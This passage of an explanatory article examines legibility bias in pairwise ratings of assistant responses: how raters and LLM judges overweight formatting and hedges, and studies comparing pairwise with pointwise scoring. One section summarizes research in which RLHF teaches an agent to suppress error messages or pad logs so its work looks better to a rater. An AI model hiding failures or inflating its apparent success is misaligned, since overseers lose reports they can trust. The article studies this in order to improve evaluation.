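# Legibility bias in pairwise preference judgments of assistant responses

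## What pairwise judgments are and what "easy to spot" means

Legibility bias is a tendency to judge writing too much by good qualities that are obvious at a glance and too little by those that take work to find. Both people and language models that judge text can have it. It matters for AI assistants because developers rely heavily on pairwise judgments, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better or calls a tie. Developers use these judgments to rank models and to help train new ones, so a bias toward tidy lists and reassuring phrases would affect both the rankings and the new models.

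Suppose a user who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Response A has a heading and a bulleted list about dose, timing and food. It includes the phrase "I can't be certain about your case, but" and ends with a claim that it has covered everything the user needs to know. It never mentions that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, especially in the stomach. Response B is three plain sentences with no formatting. It gives the bleeding warning and suggests asking a pharmacist about a different painkiller. The responses are invented, but the drug interaction is real. B is the better answer, but a rater with half a minute and no medical training could easily pick A.

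### How raters compare and score

Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, is one of the best-known places where people make pairwise judgments. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models side by side. The visitor then presses one of four buttons to choose the first answer, choose the second, declare a tie, or reject both ("both are bad"). The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted.

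Paid labelers do much the same job under closer instruction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. Other studies also record how strong the preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

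An LLM judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to do the rater's work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early prompt. It contains the user's question, both answers and a list of qualities to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to disregard the length and order of the answers, so the researchers already expected both to cause problems.

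In pointwise scoring, the rater scores one response without seeing a rival. Ouyang's contractors did some of this too, rating overall quality from 1 to 7. But one person may give a five to a response that another would give a six. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave this as their reason for building the site on comparisons. They could not easily hold a large crowd to one grading standard, but they could ask anyone to pick the better of two answers. Zheng and colleagues point out that comparison scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With 50 models, there are already 1,225 pairs. But they also warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

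Arena's votes show that absolute scores can drift while comparisons stay stable. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters could choose "both are bad", which is an absolute judgment even in a pairwise comparison because it depends on the voter's own standard. For the same pair of models, that option's share of the vote, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This stability is a good argument for comparison if the worry is drift, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because a crowd that preferred A to B in the medicine example every month for a year would also be stable.

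### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet a ranking. The usual tool for turning one into the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor a strength score s and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73, a lead of two points about 0.88, and a deficit of two points about 0.12. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

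A ranking gives each language model one score that summarizes its results against all the models it was compared with, which is how Arena's *FAQ* describes its leaderboard. Arena also sells performance analytics based on its users' judgments, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that the company had reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue.

In training, a neural network called the reward model reads a prompt and a single response and outputs a score. Developers train it on pairs in which a rater chose one response and rejected the other. The training penalty for each pair is −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where s is the response's score. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and training strongly pushes its score up relative to the other. Developers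 then adjust the assistant so that its responses earn high scores. The labels can come from people or from LLM judges, and the two uses also share data. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters that the company passes some of their feedback to model developers.

Arena compares each model with others thousands of times, whereas in reward modeling, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, a given response is typically compared only once. A reward model therefore has to learn from features that recur across many different responses. This bears on legibility bias because bulleted lists recur across almost every subject, while a specific piece of content, such as the interaction between sertraline and ibuprofen, hardly recurs at all.

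Neither use requires a reason for the choice. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain a prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. If 70 of 100 raters choose A in the medicine example, A scores log(70/30), or about 0.85 points, higher than B under the Bradley–Terry model, whether those 70 people looked up the drugs or just liked the list.

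### Visible and hard-to-spot virtues

What separates the list from the drug warning is the cost of detection. A visible virtue is a good quality, or the appearance of one, that a rater can detect at a glance. A hard-to-spot virtue is one that a rater finds only by checking, by knowing the subject, or by noticing that something is absent. Many features of a response have a cheap side and an expensive side:

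| Feature of the response | What a glance picks up | What takes work to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A bulleted list | The layout | Whether the items are right and whether any are missing |
| A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but" | The modest tone | Whether the matter really is uncertain |
| "I have followed all your instructions" | The claim | Whether it is true, instruction by instruction |
| A correct dosage | A number | Whether it is the right number for this drug and this patient |
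| An omitted warning | Nothing | That the warning exists and applies here |
| A well-judged refusal to speculate | A missing answer | That the evidence does not support any answer |

The first three rows are the standard examples of visible virtues, because a rater can give credit for them without checking anything. A correct dosage is a hard-to-spot virtue, since a wrong number looks just like a right one. The omitted warning is a fault, and the corresponding virtue is completeness. The refusal to speculate may be at the greatest disadvantage, because at a glance it looks like a failure to help.

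How easy a flaw is to spot depends on the rater. A pharmacist sees the omission in response A at once, while most other people need a reference book or a search. It also depends on the tools available. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that human judges can look up a source that a response cites, and recommends giving LLM judges access to the cited documents too. Response B can also make the omission easier to spot, because a rater who reads its bleeding warning has a reason to wonder why A lacks one. But the rater still has to find out whether the warning is correct or alarmist.

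### The bias as a gap between two verdicts

A rater who compares two responses at normal speed may reach a different verdict than the same rater would reach, by the same standard for what makes an answer good, after a full check. A full check requires time to read both responses closely, access to references and enough knowledge to use them. Legibility bias is the part of the gap between the two verdicts that favors strengths that are easy to spot.

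Suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose A over B quickly, but only 10 of 100 would still choose it after a full check. On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's lead of 0.85 points becomes a deficit of about 2.2, so the quick votes overrated A relative to B by roughly three points. One pair is weak evidence of bias, because the raters may have missed a fact that they would have missed just as often if the formatting had been swapped. Showing bias requires a pattern over many pairs, in which raters' mistakes favor the response with more visible virtues more often than the other.

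Mistakes that favor each side equally often are noise, and pairwise judgments contain a lot of it. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response 68% of the time.

Full checks take a lot of work, so experimenters use substitutes. One method is to hold quality fixed and change only the style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took responses that followed a set of formatting instructions and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without breaking the instructions. A judge assessing only compliance should then call a tie. Another method is to establish in advance which response is better and make the worse one look attractive. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) assembled 419 pairs in which one output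 is objectively better. In 319 of them, the worse output departs from the instruction, often while looking good. Both methods need someone who can determine quality beforehand, which is feasible for a formatting rule or a drug interaction but much harder for a decision not to speculate.

### Taste, position and readability

Some people like clear layout and would still like it however much they checked the answers. If both medicine answers had mentioned the bleeding risk, choosing the tidier one would be sensible. This kind of preference is not legibility bias, which by definition disappears after a full check.

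It is hard to tell from votes alone whether people wanted an easy-to-spot feature or used it to judge something harder to check. *DSArena* (2026) compared human voters with three LLM judges on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports. Each judge agreed with the voters about two-thirds of the time. The voters gave relatively more weight than the judges to visual clarity and presentation, and relatively less to statistical justification. They may have judged the soundness of the analysis by its charts, or they may, reasonably, have wanted charts. Comparing their votes with an LLM judge's can't settle which, but seeing how the same voters choose after someone explains the statistics to them would.

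Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioral research to argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. They regard this as common in judgments about values. If they are right, a full check may have no settled verdict to uncover. The definition of legibility bias therefore applies most clearly where checking reveals a fact, as with sertraline and ibuprofen, and less clearly where it reveals only more considerations.

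Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first (or second), is easier to separate. Zheng and colleagues gave three LLM judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving matching verdicts in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8% and favored the first answer in 75%. Their stricter remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same response wins twice. This doesn't reduce legibility bias, because a response has the same bullets and promises in either position.

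In "legibility bias", "legibility" refers to how easily a rater can see that a response is good. The word ordinarily refers to how easy a text is to follow, and response B is very legible in that sense because anyone can understand its three plain sentences.

The name is only a description, and papers on the subject mostly use the terms superficial, stylistic or distractor features. *compar:IA* (2026), about a comparison site run by the French government, warns that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may rely on "superficial cues" such as length, tone or formatting. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses "salience bias" for a preference based on length. Tripathi and colleagues define "distractor feature" more strictly, as a feature that has no bearing on the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. Many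 easily seen strengths do bear on the criterion, so they would not count as distractors. A clear list of doses and times, for example, is useful to someone with a sore back, and a rater who gives A credit for it is mistaken only if that credit outweighs the bleeding risk.

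## Why a rater might give visible virtues too much weight

A rater without bad priorities can still pick the wrong medicine answer if they notice A's tidy list more often than the drug warning that A lacks. A small addition to the Bradley–Terry formula shows how far this uneven noticing can shift a vote. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

### A model of noticing

Suppose that two responses differ in several ways, and label each difference k. Let Δ_k be +1 if the difference favors A and −1 if it favors B. Let w_k be the weight that the rater would give it after a full check, and p_k the probability that the rater notices it at normal speed. The rater adds up only the differences that he or she has noticed:

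P(A beats B) = σ(Σ w_k Δ_k), where the sum runs over the noticed differences.

In the medicine example, let A's list have a weight of 1 and a 0.9 chance of catching the rater's attention. Let B's bleeding warning have a weight of 2 and a 0.3 chance. A full check picks up both, which gives A a total of 1 − 2 = −1 and a 27% chance of winning. At normal speed there are four possibilities. If noticing one difference has no effect on noticing the other, they work out as follows:

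| What the rater notices | How often | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list | 63% | 73% |
| The list and the warning | 27% | 27% |
| Neither | 7% | 50% |
| Only the warning | 3% | 12% |

Averaged over the four cases, A's chance is about 57%, so A is the favorite at normal speed. After a full check, though, the same raters with the same priorities would choose B almost three times in four. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the quick votes overrate A by about 1.3 points. Collecting more votes would not help, because a larger sample only estimates the 57% more precisely. It would help if raters noticed the warning more often, and A would stop being the favorite once they spotted it about 46% of the time.

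Inattention alone does not produce this result. If raters noticed the list and the warning equally often, B, the better response, would still win most of the votes at any rate above zero. At a rate of 50%, A would get about 40% of the votes, so B's lead would be smaller than if raters always noticed both.

By the same arithmetic, a writer or a training process has a reason to favor the list. If two responses are identical, adding the list to one gives it a 71% chance of winning at normal speed, while adding the warning instead gives it only 61%. After a full check, the chances would be 73% and 88%.

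In the model, raters correctly weigh whatever they notice, but there is some evidence that LLM judges do not. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had judges list the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had accurately described what was wrong with the worse response and preferred it anyway. The researchers looked only at wrong verdicts, so the figure does not show how often judges ignore a flaw they have found.

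The weights can go wrong through what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution. Someone who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, often without realizing it. Judging whether the advice on ibuprofen is complete takes medical knowledge, so a rater might instead judge whether it looks thorough, which takes only a glance. The idea depends on what Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, calls accessibility, the ease with which thoughts come to mind. If raters treat the list as a sign of thoroughness and give it a weight of 2 instead of 1, A's share of the quick votes rises from 57% to about 73%.

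Treating tidiness as a sign of completeness is a sensible shortcut as long as tidy answers tend to be complete, but it fails when someone can make an answer tidy without making it complete.

### Comparison and surface features

Seeing two responses side by side might change both what a rater notices and how much weight the rater gives it. Jeong and colleagues argue that the comparison makes raters more likely to overweight visible virtues. In their example, an interviewer choosing between two candidates for a research engineering job favors Alice for her fluent speech, even though Bob may have the stronger technical skills. They suggest that a judge who sees one response at a time can concentrate on whether it follows the instruction, without being distracted by how it differs from another. In support, they cite experiments from the 1970s by Peter Wright, John Payne and others on how people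 simplify difficult decisions.

Those experiments don't support the argument well enough. In *Contingent Decision Behavior* (1982), a later review of the field, Payne reports that people choosing between two options generally weighed good points against bad ones. When there were more options, they turned to shortcuts, such as rejecting every option that failed on one attribute. In Payne's 1976 experiment, 17 of the 18 participants followed this pattern. A pairwise judgment has only two options, so this evidence suggests that people would make it fairly carefully. Long responses might still overload a rater, because people also become more selective and choose less well as the information about each option grows. Comparing two long responses also takes twice as much reading as scoring one.

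Wright found that people under time pressure gave more weight to negative information. According to Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, some later experiments replicated this, while others found a shift toward positive information. They reconcile these results by proposing that people in a hurry concentrate on whatever is most important in the task. A hurried rater might therefore focus on a serious fault if it is visible, but A's fault is a missing sentence.

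Payne's review contains better evidence that people favor visible information. Paul Slovic proposed that people mostly use the information in front of them, in the form it is given, and discount anything they would have to remember, infer or convert. Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein also showed that when a display seems complete, people can overlook the possibility that something is missing. A's list of dose, timing and food seems complete in this way, but it would seem just as complete if B were not on the screen. These findings help explain why a rater misses hidden faults in general, but they give no particular reason to think that comparing responses is the cause.

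One finding that does depend on comparison is that people sometimes give more weight to attributes that both options have than to attributes that only one has, apparently because shared attributes are easier to compare. Both medicine answers have a layout and a tone, but only B mentions bleeding, so this tendency would favor A. Payne also reports support for the opposite tendency, in which an attribute that is sometimes missing attracts extra attention, and this would favor B.

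Another possible explanation is the prominence effect, which Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described in 1988. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) recounts one of the experiments. Participants considered two applicants for a job as a production engineer. One had a technical score of 86 and a human relations score of 76, and the other had 78 and 91. Most of those asked to choose between them picked the first. Other participants saw the same applicants with one score missing and filled in the score that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers typically implied that they would have preferred the second.

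Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the most important attribute, here technical skill, more weight when they choose than when they work out a match. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people also favored the most important attribute when they judged how strongly they preferred one option. When people rated options on a scale, the weight they gave that attribute fell between its weight in choosing and in matching.

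In these experiments, the "prominent" attribute is the one people consider most important, not the most eye-catching one, so the results don't imply that choosing favors bullet points. A rater who cares most about safety should, if anything, lean further toward B when choosing than when scoring, provided they notice the warning. The effect would favor A only among raters who already think presentation matters most, or who judge thoroughness by how thorough a response looks.

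### When a rival makes quality easier to judge

Experiments with secondhand dictionaries suggest the opposite. Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors shopping for a used music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each, while others saw only one.

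Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the intact dictionary, although the evidence for that difference was weak on its own (p = 0.1). The reversal between the two conditions was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore have little besides the cover to judge it by, while those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other. Hsee generalized this into the evaluability hypothesis: attributes that are hard to judge in isolation have more influence when people evaluate options together, and attributes that are easy to judge have relatively less.

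The same pattern appeared with job applicants, CD players and ice cream. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) reported the ice cream study. The table gives the average salary or price participants were willing to pay. In each pair, the option that is stronger on the hard-to-judge attribute comes first.

| Options | Judged alone | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 relevant programs and a 3.0 grade average; programmer with 10 programs and a 4.9 average | $26,800; $32,700 | $33,200; $31,200 |
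| CD player with 0.003% distortion that holds 5 discs; CD player with 0.01% distortion that holds 20 | $212; $256 | $228; $204 |
| The same CD players, after an explanation of the distortion figures | $222; $177 | $222; $186 |
| 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup; 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup | $1.66; $2.26 | $1.85; $1.56 |

The ice cream result is the clearest case of a mistake, because one serving was larger than the other. Students who saw only the smaller serving offered 60 cents more on average than students who saw only the larger one. The smaller serving looked generous because it overfilled its cup, while the larger one looked stingy because it didn't fill its cup. When people saw the two side by side, they could see which had more ice cream.

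The CD player experiment is the best evidence about the cause, because Hsee changed only how easy one attribute was to judge. All 202 students learned that less distortion means better sound, and some also learned that most players had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. Those who knew the range preferred the low-distortion player whether they saw one player or two, so the reversal disappeared. The prominence effect can't easily explain this, since knowing the range doesn't make sound quality more important.

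A rater can also get a standard of comparison from experience. In another experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated a fictional university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, using the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. When students had no information about the exam, the average rating was 5.13 for a score of 1,100 and 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. By the same logic, a rater who has read hundreds of answers about painkillers would have less need of a second answer for comparison when judging the next one.

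If Hsee is right, scoring one response at a time could produce more legibility bias than comparing two. Hsee advised companies and job applicants to seek direct comparison when their advantages are hard to judge and avoid it when their advantages are easy to judge. By the same reasoning, response B might do better in a direct comparison, because its advantages are hard to judge.

Side-by-side judgment can also mislead. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments do not establish whether either way of judging is reliable. A shopper who compares the CD players may pay extra for an inaudible difference in distortion. Likewise, a slight difference in layout that a rater would never notice in a single response may become obvious beside another.

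### Interpreting a number and checking a fact

The dictionaries differ from the medicine answers in that every student could read the number 20,000 and knew that more entries are better. The students couldn't tell whether 20,000 was a lot until they had a second number to compare it with. Hsee and colleagues call an attribute hard to evaluate when people know its value but have trouble telling how desirable that value is. They also assume that people know whether a higher or lower value is better.

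A rater with no medical training may lack both pieces of knowledge. In the noticing model, reading B's warning raises p_k, the chance of noticing the difference, but does not show whether Δ_k is +1 or −1. The difference favors B if the warning is true and A if it is a needless scare.

Suppose one response gives a maximum daily dose of 1,200 milligrams and the other gives 2,400. A rater who sees both can tell from the contradiction that something needs checking, while a rater who sees only one has no reason to suspect a problem. But without a reference, the first rater can't tell whether either dose is right, and may choose the response with the more professional layout. If both responses leave out the drug's bleeding risk, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

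Comparison should therefore help most with qualities that a reader can see but can't place on a scale, such as the depth of an explanation or the number of side effects it covers. It should help much less with facts that the reader has to look up. This may be one reason experiments comparing the two formats disagree. Jeong and colleagues found that each format did better on a different set of test pairs.

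### Training on partly observed behavior

Raters' mistakes become more serious when developers train an assistant on them, because training pushes the assistant toward whatever raters judge favorably. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's choices. In the paper's setup, a rater compares two episodes of an AI agent's work but sees only part of what happened in each.

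Let s be a full episode and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only some evidence of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what took place. Let G_obs(s) be the value that the rater expects on the strength of that belief, or in other words how good the episode looks. The rater then chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, using apparent values in place of true ones:

P(rater prefers s to s′) = σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))),

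where β is a positive number that determines how closely the choices follow the difference. With enough comparisons, standard training favors the agent with the highest average G_obs, which may not be the agent with the highest average G.

When G_obs is higher than G, the rater overestimates the episode by the difference, and when it is lower, the rater underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference agent:

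- An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more on average than they overestimate the reference agent, and it also looks better on average.
- An agent shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less on average than they underestimate the reference agent, but it is truly worse on average.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

Their main theorem compares an agent that looks as good as possible but is not truly best with one that is truly best but does not look as good as possible. The first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

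For any agent, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The best-looking agent has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best agent, so its gap is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best agent. In the first case it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and in the second, that of overjustification.

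Lang and colleagues illustrate each failure with an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. In one example, the agent can suppress error messages, so a log with no message about the second package could mean that the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install the package. If the rater rarely suspects a hidden failure, the agent learns during training to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

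In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater tends to read silence as a skipped installation, the agent learns in training to print a long log proving that it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read it. This is called overjustification, and it means that a more suspicious rater is not a complete solution, because suspicion also gives the agent an incentive to display its work for the rater's approval. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent's behavior changed almost exactly where the calculations predicted.

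The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The same episode always looks the same to the rater, although different episodes may look alike.
- The rater's choices follow the formula above, and there are unlimited comparisons to learn from.
- The training method treats the rater as someone who sees everything.
- The rater does not know exactly how the agent tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who did know could allow for it, and apparent and true value would then agree on average.

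Lang and colleagues regard the choice formula as optimistic, since real people make further mistakes.

Applying Lang and colleagues' analysis to written responses takes some interpretation. The rater can read all of response A but can't see the fact that would expose its omission. Response A is polished but incomplete, which resembles the case of the suppressed error message. An answer that buries three useful sentences under evidence of its own thoroughness resembles the long log. The analysis also leaves out agents that tell the rater how well the work went, as A does when it ends by claiming to have covered everything.

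Developers who knew exactly what a rater saw and believed could try to correct for what the rater couldn't see by working backward from the rater's choices to the true values. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard training had failed. The corrected method found the best behavior in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

Different values can lead to identical choices. If a rater would judge every response the same way under two sets of values, no number of votes is enough to show which set the rater holds. For example, someone who never learns that taking ibuprofen with sertraline raises the risk of bleeding may vote the same way whether or not they care about bleeding.

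## Whether comparing two responses makes the bias worse than scoring each alone

Researchers have studied this question mostly with LLM judges. The two main studies both concluded that comparing responses makes a judge more vulnerable to style. Tripathi and colleagues found that restyling the losing response made it win about 35% of the time when judges compared responses, but 9% of the time when they scored each one alone. Jeong and colleagues found that scoring each response alone was more accurate on pairs built to mislead, while comparing them was usually more accurate on ordinary pairs.

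These results don't establish that comparison makes legibility bias worse in general. Scoring each response alone often misses real differences in quality as well as differences in style. On misleading pairs, comparing was almost no worse than scoring separately with the best judge that Jeong and colleagues tested.

### Restyling a response without improving it

Tripathi and colleagues use the term *distracted evaluation* for a verdict that changes because of a distractor feature. Suppose that a judge assesses a response y to a prompt x by a criterion p, and that adding a distractor f turns the response into y_f. The judge is distracted if

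R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p) even though p(y) = p(y_f),

where R is the judge's verdict and p(y) is how well the response meets the criterion.

The three features they tried were assertiveness, sycophancy and *prolixity*, which here means dense prose with advanced vocabulary and complicated sentences.

In one example, a user asks how many passengers boarded a bus at the terminal. The right answer is 38, but the original response gives 15. A model rewrote this response in different styles, with instructions to leave mistakes alone. In the assertive version, it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. In the prolix version, "the initial embarkation at the terminal comprised 15 individuals". The sycophantic version includes thanks to the user for an interesting problem.

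The judges were four open models, two small (3 billion parameters) and two large (70 and 72 billion), from the Llama and Qwen families. For comparisons, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the results. For pointwise scoring, the judge scored each response from 1 to 7.

The first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three rules and then restyled them, so by those rules the two versions should have tied. The judges usually gave both versions the same score when they scored each one alone, but when they compared the two, they almost never declared a tie and tended to pick the restyled version.

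The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with responses from six models. Answers to these questions can't be checked automatically, so the researchers first recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then restyled the rejected response and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the restyled response.

| Judge | Ties on equal pairs, comparing | Ties on equal pairs, scoring | Flips on MT-Bench, comparing | Flips on MT-Bench, scoring |
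|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The three features had about the same effect, with average flip rates of 35% to 36% when judges compared two responses and 9% to 10% when they scored each one alone. Large judges were no more resistant than small ones.

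In a third experiment, the restyled response was the worse one. GPT-4 wrote responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, and the researchers made them more assertive. Before this change, the two large judges could usually identify the better response, whether they compared the two or scored each alone. Afterward, their accuracy barely changed when they scored but fell sharply when they compared, especially if the worse response had broken only one or two rules. This is better evidence against comparison than the flip rates, because a judge that picks the assertive response here has picked the worse response.

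However, restyling sometimes changed more than style. One of the printed examples is a question about the Arctic, with a rule against using "yes" or "no" anywhere in the response. The assertive version breaks this rule by calling the region "no place for the faint of heart" and saying that summer offers "NO REAL WARMTH", so a judge that gave both versions the same score would have missed the violation.

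### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy instead of flips. They used the 319 misleading pairs in LLMBar, the test set from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In the largest category of these pairs, the worse output is a polished answer to a similar but different request. For ordinary pairs, they used 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench responses.

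In the pointwise format, the response with the higher score won. The table shows how often each format agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
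| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring responses alone did better on all the misleading pairs, and comparing them did better on all the ordinary ones. But for GPT-4o, scoring's advantage on misleading pairs was only 1.9 percentage points, or six pairs out of 319.

A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, does not fit the pattern. Even on ordinary pairs, it was 12.6 points more accurate when scoring responses alone than when comparing them. Its accuracy when comparing misleading pairs is unclear, because the main table gives 48.6% but a later table gives 61.4%, the same as its accuracy when scoring. The later figure matches the breakdown by category printed beside it. If it is correct, comparing did not make this judge less accurate on misleading pairs. Both the preprint and the published version contain the discrepancy.

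The way the misleading pairs were selected also puts comparison at a disadvantage. The researchers who built LLMBar screened many of the candidate pairs with ChatGPT-based judges that compared the two outputs, and discarded the pairs these judges mostly got right. This helps explain how GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, could do worse than chance when comparing.

Even without the screening, giving any weight to appearance makes a judge less accurate on misleading pairs. On ordinary pairs it can help, because better responses often look better too. The reversal might therefore mean that comparing makes a judge react more to every visible difference, whether or not the difference is a good guide to quality.

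Some of the advantage of comparing on MT-Bench could come from tied scores, since a tie counts as an error when the human rater preferred one response. Jeong and colleagues checked this on 358 other ordinary pairs, using a finer score calculated from the probabilities the judge assigned to each whole number. All four GPT judges were still more accurate when comparing. GPT-4o was 93.9% accurate when comparing and 90.2% when scoring each response alone, and GPT-3.5 was 88.0% and 75.7% accurate, respectively.

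If these figures held elsewhere, the better format would depend on how common misleading pairs are. GPT-4o would be more accurate overall when comparing responses than when scoring each response alone, unless more than about two-thirds of the pairs were misleading. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is about 43%. Misleading pairs might be rare at first but could become more common during training if the assistant learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

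### Judging each response before comparing

In one of the 64 wrong verdicts where Jeong and colleagues' judge had already described the flaw, the instruction asked for a witty headline about a study that found that eating spinach can increase intelligence. These were the two outputs:

- "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?"
- "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!"

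The human label favors the first headline. The judge noted that the second might seem exaggerated or sensationalized, but chose it anyway. That choice is still defensible, because the second headline has a pun and states the finding, while the first casts doubt on it.

The 64 cases are weak evidence about the effect of comparison, because the researchers did not check how often a judge that scores responses separately describes a flaw and then gives a high score. The judge also appears to have been GPT-3.5, the weakest GPT model they tested, since the baseline accuracy they report for this analysis matches only that model's.

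Their proposed remedy, PRePair, has three steps:

1. The judge reads the instruction and one response, and writes a short evaluation.
2. The judge does the same for the other response, without seeing the first.
3. The judge sees both responses and both evaluations, and picks a winner.

In one case, the instruction is to give an example of artificial intelligence. One response lists about a dozen uses of AI in transport, medicine and finance, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 compared the two directly, it explained its reasoning and chose the list for its breadth. When it evaluated the list alone, it recognized that the instruction called for a single example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

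On misleading pairs, PRePair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 gained about three points, and GPT-4o got one more pair right. The reported average improvement of 24.48% across six judges is relative to each judge's starting accuracy. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, or 9 if the later figure for Llama is correct. On ordinary pairs, PRePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by two or three points and made almost no difference to the other two GPT models.

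PRePair also provides more direct evidence that seeing the other response can distort a judge's evaluation. In a control condition, the judge wrote a separate evaluation of each response in PRePair's format but could see both responses. GPT-3.5's accuracy was then only 37.6%, and GPT-4o mini's was 68.7%, so most of the benefit for these judges came from hiding the other response. GPT-4o did equally well in both conditions. PRePair still ends with a comparison, which suggests that comparing does less harm once the judge has evaluated each response on its own.

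### What a flip rate can show

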